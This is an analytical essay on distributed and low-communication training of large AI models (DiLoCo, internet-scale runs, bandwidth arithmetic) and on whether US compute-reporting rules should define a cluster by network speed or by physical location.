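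A link that is too slow for data parallelism may be fast enough for pipeline parallelism, with the same model and chips. But pipeline parallelism sends less data only when the number of tokens in a batch is below the number of parameters divided by the width. Based on figures from Chen and colleagues, this threshold is about 25 million tokens for Llama 3 405B and 96 million for DeepSeek v3. For a dense trillion-parameter model with a width of 25,600, it would be 39 million, so with batches of 60 million tokens, pipeline parallelism would send more data than data parallelism.

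Chen and colleagues simulated training Llama 3 405B across two sites, using either pipeline parallelism or data parallelism. When the link between the sites carried only 32 Gbit/s, pipeline parallelism was up to three times as fast as data parallelism. At 512 Gbit/s, a training step with pipeline parallelism took 1.3 times as long as it would in a single data center.

### What latency adds

Latency matters much less than bandwidth when sites exchange data in a few large transfers. Two sites complete a ring all-reduce in two rounds, so a distance of 1,000 kilometers adds about 10 milliseconds to a transfer that takes 3.7 seconds at 300 Gbit/s. The delay grows with the number of rounds, which is 2(K − 1) for K participants. For small messages, software often arranges the participants as a tree, which needs fewer rounds.

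Tensor parallelism would be far too slow over the same distance. A model with 80 layers needs four exchanges per layer, or 320 for each micro-batch. At 10 milliseconds each, these exchanges would add 3.2 seconds of delay that more bandwidth would not reduce. That delay alone is longer than the computing time for the whole batch in the first example.

Pipeline parallelism lies in between, since a group sometimes has to wait for its neighbor's message. Chen and colleagues tested this on the Alps supercomputer by adding artificial delays between two halves of a model with layers the size of Llama 3 70B's. Without delays, their best schedule took 0.108 seconds per micro-batch. When each message arrived about 76 milliseconds late, roughly the delay of 15,000 kilometers of fiber, it took only 0.115 seconds because the software reordered the work and used extra memory to keep more micro-batches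 in progress. When low bandwidth caused most of the delay instead, it took 0.144 seconds because messages built up faster than the link could send them.

The executive order and the proposed rule specified a bandwidth but no latency, and this omission therefore mattered little. A latency limit strict enough to exclude distant sites would mostly have excluded tensor parallelism, which developers keep inside a server or rack anyway.

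### Mixture-of-experts models

The calculations so far assume a dense model, but many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. Computing time therefore depends only on the active parameters, those used for a given token. But the batch as a whole uses practically all the experts, so the gradient still covers every parameter.

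Such a model has much less computing time in which to send the same amount of data. Epoch AI puts the ratio of total to active parameters at 18 for DeepSeek v3. If the trillion-parameter model in the second example had this ratio, each step would take only half a second to compute, but the gradient would still be 2 terabytes. The two halves would need about 32 Tbit/s between them instead of 1.8. Some models have even higher ratios. According to *ÜberWeb* (2026), Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, a ratio of about 31.

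Experts also create a new kind of traffic. If they are on different chips, every token has to travel to its experts and back in each mixture-of-experts layer, during both the forward and backward passes. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical between sites, so each site would need a complete set of experts for the layers it holds. Under data parallelism, the gradients for all of these experts would have to cross the link between sites. Pipeline parallelism would avoid this, and Chen and colleagues expect mixture-of-experts models to push developers toward splitting the layers between sites.

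### Why no single speed marks the limit

For two sites that use data parallelism with two-byte gradients and a dense model, the formulas combine into a simple rule:

bandwidth needed in bits per second ≈ 2.7 × achieved FLOP per second ÷ tokens per batch

For a dense model, the bandwidth needed does not depend on the number of parameters. A larger model has a larger gradient, but it also takes proportionally longer to compute, so the link has more time to send it. DeepMind's *How To Scale Your Model* reaches the same result for individual chips. Model size still determines how long a given link takes to send a gradient. For a mixture-of-experts model, the bandwidth needed rises by the ratio of total to active parameters.

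| Training run on two linked sites | Computing time per step | Gradient | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 2,048 H100s, 16 million tokens per batch | 8.3 seconds | 140 GB | 0.14 Tbit/s |
| The same with 4 million tokens per batch | 2.1 seconds | 140 GB | 0.54 Tbit/s |
| 4 million tokens, 2,048 B300s at 21% utilization | 1.7 seconds | 140 GB | 0.65 Tbit/s |
| 4 million tokens, 2,048 B300s at 40% utilization | 0.9 seconds | 140 GB | 1.2 Tbit/s |
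| 1 trillion parameters, dense, 10^20 OP/s, 60 million tokens | 9 seconds | 2 TB | 1.8 Tbit/s |
| The same with one parameter in 18 active | 0.5 seconds | 2 TB | 32 Tbit/s |

The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest. A 300 Gbit/s link would be enough for the first run with room to spare, but far too slow for the last. It would also be too slow for both clusters at the 10^20 OP/s threshold, at least with data parallelism. Faster chips and software that improves chip utilization both raise the required network speed, because they shorten each training step.

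Larger batches lower the network speed that training needs, but batches can only usefully grow to a certain size, called the critical batch size. Beyond it, the gradient is already so precise that more tokens barely improve it, and the developer wastes computing power. The critical size grows with the amount of training data. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments that it would be about 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, 17 times the largest batch in DeepSeek v3's training. Future runs on that scale could leave much more time between gradient exchanges.

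All these figures assume that the sites synchronize at every step. Kryś and colleagues report that newer methods often reduce the synchronization needed by a factor of up to 500. A 500-fold reduction would lower the 540 Gbit/s in the first example to about 1 Gbit/s.

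## Can one model be trained across distant sites?

Large companies have already trained models in more than one data center, and groups of contributors have trained smaller ones over the internet. A company can avoid the limits of slow links by laying enough fiber between its sites to train much as it would inside one building. Developers who can't do that use low-communication training, in which each site works alone for many steps between synchronizations.

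Kryś and colleagues distinguish such projects by who runs them. They call training "distributed" when one organization coordinates it across several distant sites, as with GPT-4.5. They call it "decentralized" when a community contributes the computers, as with the 2024 model INTELLECT-1. Other writers often use the two words interchangeably, and Epoch AI calls even a network with a single owner decentralized. The distinction matters for oversight because a government can question one company about all its sites, while a decentralized run may have dozens of owners in different countries. But the technical methods overlap, because a large company can use low-communication training too.

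### What large companies have disclosed

Google has trained models across several data centers since its first Gemini model, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though the number of sites is unclear. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 with data parallelism across several buildings near each other.

SemiAnalysis has mapped Google's sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and Google is upgrading some of them with high-bandwidth fiber. Three of the sites are about 24 kilometers apart and another is about 80 kilometers away. Latency would hardly matter over such distances. But the map only shows where Google could train one model across sites, and Google has not confirmed which sites it used for which model.

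Microsoft plans to link large AI data centers in different regions so it can train models across them. Transformer quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel as saying Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. Patel infers from such spending that Microsoft and OpenAI have worked out how to train across data centers.

The longest distance in these accounts is 1,000 kilometers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested data-parallel training of a 340-billion-parameter model in May 2025, using two data centers that far apart. Nvidia has since announced network equipment for joining data centers, an approach its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls "scale-across".

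### A run across 23 sites

In 2025, Sevilla and Troynikov of Epoch AI studied whether a company could train one model on 10 gigawatts of hardware spread over the eastern United States. In their design, each data center would sit near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber would link the 23 sites in a ring. The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips in total, which could perform 5×10^28 operations in 100 days at 30% utilization. That is about 100 times as many operations as were used to train Grok 4, whose training run was the largest at the time.

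Sevilla and Troynikov assumed a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and ordinary data parallelism with synchronization at every step. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. They allowed 0.25 seconds per step for synchronization, which would make the run at most five days longer than at a single site, even if the chips sat idle during synchronization.

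The delay over 4,800 kilometers of fiber is only 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradient is harder because it takes up 144 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it in time requires 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, or 6 million Gbit/s. This is 20,000 times the speed in the BIS proposal and 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

Such a network is affordable. One pair of fibers can carry 51.2 terabits per second, so each link needs about 120 pairs. Burying the cable costs far more than the fiber, and together they come to about $290 million. Switches add $120 million, for a total of $410 million. That is less than 1% of the study's $90 billion figure for the data centers, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

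The conclusion doesn't depend heavily on the extrapolated batch size. If the largest useful batch were half as large, each link would need about 11 petabits per second. The digging would cost the same, so the network would cost roughly $550 million. If the chips could compute during the whole transfer, each link would need only about 240 terabits per second.

The study is a calculation about sites that nobody has built. Sevilla and Troynikov used the power plants only to show that spare capacity exists, and they doubt that these plants could supply it. They also expect that permits for fiber across many states would be complicated and that long links would add points of failure. Connecting sites also does not give a developer more chips. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* concludes that training across sites would ease Europe's problems with power supply and political coordination but not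 its shortage of chips.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of low-communication training is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a procedure that repeats in rounds:

1. Several groups of chips start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy for H steps, for example 500, on its own share of the data and without contacting the others.
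3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. The result, called the outer gradient, is as large as an ordinary gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients.
5. A second piece of optimization software, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared model, and all groups start the next round from the result.

With k groups, the average in step 4 is:

average outer gradient = (1/k) × sum over all groups of (starting parameters − final parameters)

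The simplest outer optimizer would subtract this average from the starting parameters, which gives the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked poorly. They instead used Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' changes into the current one. Changes that point the same way from round to round build up, while changes in different directions tend to cancel out.

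In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model of 150 million parameters and synchronized every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as often. A single group that did all the steps one after another reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

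In the earlier example, two sites train a 70-billion-parameter model and take 2.1 seconds to compute each step. With DiLoCo, they exchange 140 gigabytes after every 500 steps, or about 17.5 minutes of computing. Over a 100 Gbit/s link, each exchange takes 11 seconds and the whole run takes about 91 days, compared with 486 to 576 days for ordinary training over the same link. At 10 Gbit/s, DiLoCo takes about 100 days. At 1 Gbit/s, each exchange takes longer than the 500 steps before it, and the run takes 186 days, slightly more than one site would need alone. All these figures assume that the model needs no extra steps to reach the same quality.

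### Smaller and less frequent transfers

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data but sends it all at once, while the chips sit idle. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. The groups synchronize a few layers at a time, in rotation, which spreads out the traffic. They keep training while the data travels and merge the result a little later. They also send each number in the outer gradient as four bits instead of the usual 16.

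In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed only 1 to 5 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s, respectively. In real training runs on 250 billion tokens, the two methods produced 1-billion-parameter models that were equally good at predicting text, but Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. The paper's largest real test used a model with 4 billion parameters and two groups.

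The three changes seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested only one of them, the overlap of computing and sending, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. The 2026 paper concluded that synchronizing a few layers at a time probably keeps the full method stable. The experiment didn't test Streaming DiLoCo as a whole, but it suggests that other developers can't simply choose which changes to adopt.

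Both versions still make every group wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Each group trains at its own speed and exchanges pieces of the model with a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program can update a piece as soon as one group has sent its version, though it usually waits briefly for more. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If a group fails, the others keep training, and the failed group later copies the current model from one of them.

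In a test, Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips spread across four regions of the United States. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a company blog post (Douillard, 2026). Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data center.

The blog post adds that the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. But the Decoupled DiLoCo paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because ordinary training had only the minimum bandwidth, and a company planning a large run would reserve much more. The important result is that the distant groups kept pace with groups in a single building.

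Hardware failures give Google a reason to use the method even within one site. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With ordinary training, the chips spent 58% of their time on useful work, even when the software could continue without the failed ones. When split into eight independent groups, they spent 88% of their time on useful work.

### Training over the internet

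Home connections are far slower than Google's links. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, puts typical home upload speeds at about 60 megabits per second and calculates that training a model like DeepSeek v3 at this speed with ordinary methods would take 5,000 years. The projects that train over the internet therefore all compress their updates, exchange them less often, or do both.

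The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 using computers on several continents. It used DiLoCo with 100 steps per round and sent eight bits per number. Each round took about 38 minutes of computing and another 8.3 minutes of synchronizing, according to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) in *Covenant-72B*. They trained a much larger model with newer methods.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
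|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training data | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Total operations | 6×10^22 | About 5×10^23 |
| Groups at one time | Up to 14, with eight H100s each | Up to 20, with at least eight B200s each |
| Time spent computing | 82% | 94.5% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 32.7% | 67.1% |

Covenant-72B's groups synchronized every 30 steps. Each group sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096 in its outer gradient, using two bits for each number plus its position, which made each transfer about 146 times smaller. The group stored the rest and added most of it to the next round's outer gradient, so small changes could accumulate until they were large enough to send. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication.

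Lidin and colleagues report bandwidth limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these don't fit their other figures. At 32 bits per number, the outer gradient takes up 288 gigabytes, so each group has to upload about 2 gigabytes after compression. That takes 143 seconds at 110 megabits per second, twice the reported total. The numbers would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second, since downloading the updates of 19 other groups at 500 megabytes per second (4 Gbit/s) would take about 75 seconds. The links would still be 75 times slower than the 300 Gbit/s in BIS's proposal.

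Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, and at least 70 participants did. A program tested their updates on small samples of data, rejected those that seemed copied or useless, and used a blockchain to coordinate the work. On average, about 17 groups contributed to each round.

The finished model scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, with 67.1% against 65.6%, but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Llama 2 had almost twice as much training data, while Covenant-72B had newer data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, but it does show that a model trained this way can be about as good as a conventional one of the same size from a few years earlier. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, did much worse, scoring 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

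In June 2025, the newsletter *Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025) covered a distributed training run for an even larger model, with about 100 billion parameters. This was probably the run in *DiLoCoX*, which describes how the company 0G trained a model with 107 billion parameters over 1 Gbit/s connections. The parameter count alone is a poor guide to the scale of the run, because the amount of computing also depends on the number of training tokens.

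Every DiLoCo variant requires each group to hold a complete copy of the model, which excludes most home computers. Pluralis Research avoids this with pipeline parallelism, giving each participant only some of the layers. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis compresses the activations up to 100-fold and has trained a model with 8 billion parameters.

### How far behind the largest runs?

In December 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Covenant-72B used about 5×10^23 operations, which is still roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one job in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, it could perform that many operations in under 20 minutes.

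Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest conventional runs. At these rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, mainly because of the number of chips involved. Covenant-72B used at most about 20 groups at a time, each with eight B200s. Those 160 chips are equivalent to roughly 360 H100s, compared with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2.

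Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, based on the sizes of past volunteer projects and the Bitcoin network. It considers internet training runs as large as the largest conventional ones technically feasible, but thinks contributors are unlikely to pool enough hardware this decade.

### The cost in quality

Independent copies of a model diverge between synchronizations, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by training models of seven sizes with one, two, four or eight groups. Models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, and the groups synchronized every 30 steps. The table gives the loss, or error in predicting new text, for three of the sizes.

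| Parameters | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, one group | DiLoCo, two groups | DiLoCo, eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.351 |

With eight groups, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's for the smallest model, but 1.1% higher for the largest. With two groups, the largest model did slightly better than with ordinary training. Charles and colleagues used these trends to predict results for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. When they trained those models, DiLoCo again did better than ordinary training, as predicted, while communicating over 100 times less.

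This does not mean that splitting a run improves the model. DiLoCo had the lowest loss at every model size when it used one group, which means it used the outer optimizer without splitting the work. The outer optimizer seems to help enough to offset the harm from splitting the work between two groups, but not among eight. A developer with one large cluster can use the same optimizer and avoid that harm.

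Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in training compute. Epoch AI calculated from these results that going from one group to eight has the same effect as reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend, it estimated that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested this estimate, which extrapolates far beyond eight groups.

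Google's later results are mixed but mostly close to those of ordinary training. In tests reported in the Decoupled DiLoCo paper, a 9-billion-parameter model trained in eight groups averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks, against 67.8% with ordinary training, and 55.3% on image benchmarks, against 56.2%. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training did. How well the method works may therefore depend on how carefully developers choose its settings.

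### Reinforcement learning needs less communication

After pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems in mathematics or programming, software scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful kinds of answers more likely. The chips that generate the attempts need a recent copy of the model, but they don't have to exchange gradients. They send back text, and a 10,000-token attempt is only about 40 kilobytes.

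The copies of the model are much larger, but they don't have to arrive immediately. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the chips keep generating attempts with a version that is often two to five updates old while the next one downloads. Generating attempts also takes much of the compute. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, used four times as much for generation as for updating the model, and drew on more than 800 machines.

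The machines that update the model still have to combine gradients, so at least this part of the work benefits from a fast network. It is also unclear how much INTELLECT-2 gained from its training. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than its starting model, though they note that general flaws in reinforcement learning could explain this. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

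### Does location still matter?

This evidence could mean that location is ceasing to matter. A company can join gigawatts of chips with fiber for less than 1% of what the data centers cost. Google used low-communication training to keep distant groups of chips working at full speed over links that are slow by data center standards. The loss in quality from this method also shrinks as models grow, so it may be smallest for the largest models.

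But the best-funded developers keep building giant campuses. Crusoe, a data center company, has designed a site in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts. Transformer takes such projects as a sign that training across several sites is substantially less efficient. This is weak evidence, because a single campus is also simpler to manage and has uses besides training. Epoch AI offers a better explanation, that a dense cluster is more flexible. It can run any training method, including future ones that need more communication than a network of distant sites can support.

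Low-communication training doesn't remove the advantage of having more chips either. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to adopt any improvements from decentralized projects and stay ahead because they own far more hardware. These companies can now choose to train across distant sites and accept the drawbacks. Bandwidth is still a nuisance for internet projects, but the shortage of chips holds them back more.

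When large companies spread training across sites may depend more on electricity than on networking. Grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, and utilities often prefer several smaller customers in different regions to one very large one. Sevilla and Troynikov expected companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle site has already reached about a gigawatt.

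## Why define a cluster by its network rather than its location?

BIS published no reason for dropping the single-data-center condition, so the arguments on both sides come from other sources. Kryś and colleagues wrote about power limits and how easily a regulator can find one large site, and Ansari wrote about ways to find it, but none of them addressed this definition. The arguments about floor plans, splitting, ease of use and cloud regions are inferred from the wording of the US texts.

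The 2023 order required both a fast network and a shared location, while the 2024 proposal kept only the network requirement. The dispute is therefore about whether to add a location condition to a network test. By contrast, US export controls define a supercomputer with a limit on its size in cubic feet and no network speed requirement.

### Training capacity

The case for defining a cluster by its network starts with the rule's purpose. In its 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS wrote that the government needed to know how many US companies were developing, planned to develop or had the hardware to develop dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. A company with two campuses has the hardware to develop such a model if the campuses can train it together, which depends much more on the link between them than on their locations.

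This argument is a good reason to drop the single-data-center condition, but it gives weaker support for any particular speed. The bandwidth needed for ordinary training varies more than 200-fold between plausible runs, and low-communication methods reduce it much further. A company with a 100 Gbit/s link between its sites might also have the necessary hardware, but the proposal would not have counted those sites together.

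BIS's stated purpose also concerns companies more than clusters. Counting each company's AI chips would have given BIS much of the information it wanted without anyone having to decide where a cluster ends. But the count would have included chips spread over many small, poorly connected sites, which is presumably why the order set a network condition.

### The same chips in different buildings

Suppose two companies each buy 120,000 H100s and connect them with a 400 Gbit/s network. One company puts them all in one building. The other splits them between two warehouses 300 meters apart. A signal crosses the gap in 1.5 microseconds, so both companies can train the same models at practically the same speed. But if "single datacenter" means one building and the companies count operations in 16-bit arithmetic, only the first company has to report under the order.

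A supporter of the order could reply that a data center is the whole site, including both warehouses. This solves the problem for the two warehouses, but not for buildings three or thirty kilometers apart. A fixed distance would be clearer, such as the 10 kilometers Epoch AI uses as a rule of thumb for grouping buildings.

Any distance limit is arbitrary, but so is the 300 Gbit/s threshold, and laws contain many arbitrary numbers. It matters more whether crossing the threshold changes anything the regulator cares about. Moving a building from 9 to 11 kilometers away has almost no effect on what it can help to train, while slowing its link from 400 to 200 Gbit/s can have a large effect, at least for a developer who synchronizes at every step.

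### Power limits

Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that the largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Developers struggle to get that much power in one place, but they can use several smaller data centers instead. Kryś and colleagues expect power limits to make this more common. A developer that does this to get enough power isn't trying to avoid the order's requirements, but under the order it would have to count each data center separately.

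How much a location test would miss depends on the size of a typical site compared with the threshold. The H100 servers needed for 10^20 OP/s draw about 63 megawatts before cooling if the owner counts 8-bit operations, and 125 megawatts if it counts 16-bit ones. The largest sites now have around a gigawatt, so each exceeds the threshold by itself and would still have to be reported under a location test. The test would miss only groups of much smaller sites.

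This would change if a regulator raised the threshold, say to 10^21 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, to keep up with better hardware. A cluster of Nvidia's B300 chips would need roughly 780 megawatts to reach that speed, assuming 14 kilowatts for an eight-chip server. In Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt training network, each of the 23 sites would have 300 to 800 megawatts. With B300s, probably none of them would reach the higher threshold, so the network could carry out the largest training run in history without containing any reportable clusters.

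### A reason to split

A location test also gives owners a reason to divide their hardware. The company with 120,000 H100s in one building could have put half of them somewhere else and had nothing to report. It would have lost very little training capacity if it connected the two halves with enough fiber, which costs little compared with the data centers. Kryś and colleagues describe a similar way to evade thresholds on training runs. In what they call compute structuring, a developer divides one run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a smaller job.

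Whether an owner would split a cluster depends on what it would avoid by doing so. BIS estimated that its proposed reports would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's time. No company would redesign a data center worth billions of dollars to save that. A company might do so to keep its plans secret or to escape a rule that required a license. The possibility of splitting is therefore a weak objection to a location test in a light reporting rule, but a much stronger one in a strict rule. Under a network test, an owner could instead escape the rule by keeping the links between its sites below the threshold speed.

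### Inspecting a site

Defining a cluster by location has practical advantages for enforcement. The Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on for its proposal, allows the government to inspect a company's premises and property as well as its records. Inspectors at a data center can count racks, read the power meter and compare what they find with the owner's report. If a cluster is split between two linked campuses, inspectors at one would find only half of the hardware and the fiber connecting it to the rest.

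A single site is also easier to shut down, since the government can have its power disconnected. Kryś and colleagues warn that fully decentralized training could leave no obvious place to intervene. Two campuses with the same owner pose a much smaller problem, because the government can order the owner to stop.

The order also asked for each cluster's location. An address is enough for a cluster in one data center. For a cluster with campuses in Ohio and Texas, the location might mean the larger campus, the site that coordinates the work, or both campuses. The proposal gave no guidance on which to report.

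A rule can easily solve this problem by making owners list the address and computing power of every site in the cluster. The rule can still use network speed to decide who reports, and collecting the locations addresses much of the case for a location test.

### Finding a site from outside

A regulator also has to find owners who don't report. Kryś and colleagues call large single sites "easily detectable", and Ansari describes two ways to detect them. Utilities already meter data centers' electricity use, and large training runs draw a lot of power for long periods. Infrared cameras can pick up the heat of an undeclared data center. Ordinary satellite images, like those Epoch AI uses, also help.

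Power use gives only a rough idea of computing power. A site that uses 100 megawatts for its servers could hold about 80,000 H100s, with a theoretical maximum of 0.8×10^20 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 57,000 B300s, with a maximum of 1.3×10^20 OP/s. Only the B300s would put the site above the US threshold.

Power use also doesn't show what the chips are doing. Ansari points out that climate simulations and financial modeling can look much like AI training in power data, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Small training runs are hard to notice. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

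Regulators could identify AI training more reliably with data from inside a data center. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. But researchers have not systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud providers.

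Under a location test, a rough estimate of a data center's size can be enough. A regulator who sees a 300-megawatt AI data center and has no report on it can ask the owner why it wasn't reported. Under a network test, two 75-megawatt campuses are harder to judge because they may or may not form one cluster. The fiber between them is underground, and a satellite image can't show how much data it carries.

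### Ease of use

A definition based on location is easier to apply, because every company knows how many data centers it uses, while a network test requires someone to trace the links between them and compare their speeds. This advantage is slight for the companies that BIS had in mind, all of which it described as "well-resourced". According to Ansari, cloud providers already record how their AI chips are networked, along with power use and traffic, for purposes such as billing and fraud detection.

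The phrase "one data center" can also be hard to apply, as the two warehouses show. An owner with a single large building can apply it easily, but one with a campus, or with rented halls in a building shared with other companies, may need legal advice on what counts as one data center.

### Ordinary cloud regions

A test based only on the network can also count machines that never work together. Cloud companies group their data centers into regions, usually within one metropolitan area, and connect the data centers in each region with fast fiber so that customers' services keep running if one site fails.

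Suppose a region has 12 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, connected at 400 Gbit/s. Each data center has a theoretical maximum of just under 10^19 OP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, about a tenth of the US threshold. Together they have 1.2×10^20 OP/s, which is over the threshold. The provider rents the chips in small numbers to thousands of customers and has never trained a model across the region, but on the broader reading of BIS's proposal it owns a reportable cluster.

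The proposal let a chain of fast links extend a cluster from site to site, so a provider's whole national network could become a single cluster. The provider might then report one total, which would be less useful to the government than a list of separate sites.

Whether a rule should count the region depends on the rule's purpose. The provider could stop renting out the chips and train a large model on them, so a rule about what owners can do should include the region. But if the rule is meant to warn the government of likely training runs, counting the region would produce a false alarm. The US export rule of November 2026 seems to include such regions on purpose, since its description of "linked data centers" fits a cloud region. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes the term as sites whose network lets them pool their capacity,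 spread work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one.

### A supercomputer in 41,600 cubic feet

The clearest precedent for a location test comes from the export regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security. In their August 2026 text, section 772.1 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a supercomputer as a computing system that meets two conditions:

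- a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic (a petaflop here is 10^15 operations per second)
- a volume, or "envelope", of 41,600 cubic feet or less that contains this computing power

A note illustrates the volume with racks that measure 4 by 4 feet and are 6.5 feet high. At that height, 41,600 cubic feet covers 6,400 square feet of floor, which is a square hall 80 feet on each side with room for 400 racks. The envelope may include empty space between racks and extend over adjacent floors. A second note describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of closely coupled cores connected by networking technology, but sets no minimum speed. The only firm requirement for a connection comes from the word "system", which the regulations define as items that "operate together to perform a function".

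The wording may have changed since August, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November export rule, amends part 772, which contains this definition and many others. The rule's summary mentions no change to the definition of a supercomputer.

The supercomputer definition covers much smaller machines than the cluster definitions do. An H100 has a peak speed of 67 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, so about 1,500 H100s meet the definition. At 32 chips per rack, they fill 47 of the 400 rack spaces. The cluster threshold of 10^20 OP/s requires 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. Each campus in the two-campus example therefore contains far more than one supercomputer, whether or not a link joins the two campuses.

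The limit on the envelope's size matters more for systems near the 100-petaflop threshold. If a company puts 900 H100s in each of two buildings and joins them with fast fiber, the system has about 120 petaflops, but no envelope of the permitted size contains 100 petaflops. The system therefore doesn't count as a supercomputer, although it would if all 1,800 chips were in one hall.

An owner could also spread out the racks. To stay below 100 petaflops in every envelope, 100,000 H100s would need about 435,000 square feet of floor, almost nine times the area of the racks. This is possible in a very large building, but it would be wasteful and require longer cables. It also might not work, because the definition doesn't specify the envelope's shape, and BIS could perhaps draw a long, narrow envelope that follows the rows of racks and leaves out the empty floor.

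Number formats create another problem. Developers mostly train AI models in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, while scientific simulations often need 64 bits. The definition would miss chips designed only for the shorter formats, no matter how many an owner put in one room. It would also count a machine built for weather forecasting that is poorly suited to training AI.

These gaps matter less for the definition's actual purpose, which is to restrict exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it controls supercomputing capacity because such capacity is used to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The supercomputer provisions originally applied to China and Macau, and the 2023 rule extended them to all countries under a US arms embargo. A dense machine in one hall is a reasonable target for such a control, since scientific supercomputers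 are usually built that way and exporters often know where their goods will go.

### Which test suits which purpose

Location is the better basis for early notice of a new site, because the land, permits and grid connection are all tied to one place. But a developer may be able to join two existing sites within months by leasing unused fiber. A location test would give no warning of this, because neither building has to change.

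Inspection also favors location, although a list of addresses serves inspectors just as well as a definition limited to one data center.

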